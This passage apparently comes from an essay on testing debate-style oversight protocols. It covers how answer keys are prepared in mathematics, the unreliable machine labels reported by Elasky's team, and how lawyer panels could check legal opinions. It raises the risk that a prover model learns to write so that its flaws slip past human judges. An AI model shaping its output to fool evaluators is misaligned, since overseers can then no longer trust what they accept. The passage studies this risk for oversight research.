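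All of this is feasible in mathematics, where researchers can know the answers, although the answer keys still have to be prepared carefully. In a later account of their work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky's team report that machine-generated labels were often wrong, so they abandoned several datasets. For legal opinions, researchers could ask a panel of lawyers to look for flaws in the accepted opinions, without telling the lawyers which protocol had accepted each one. But the lawyers might miss the same flaws as the judge, especially if the prover had learned to write for readers like them.
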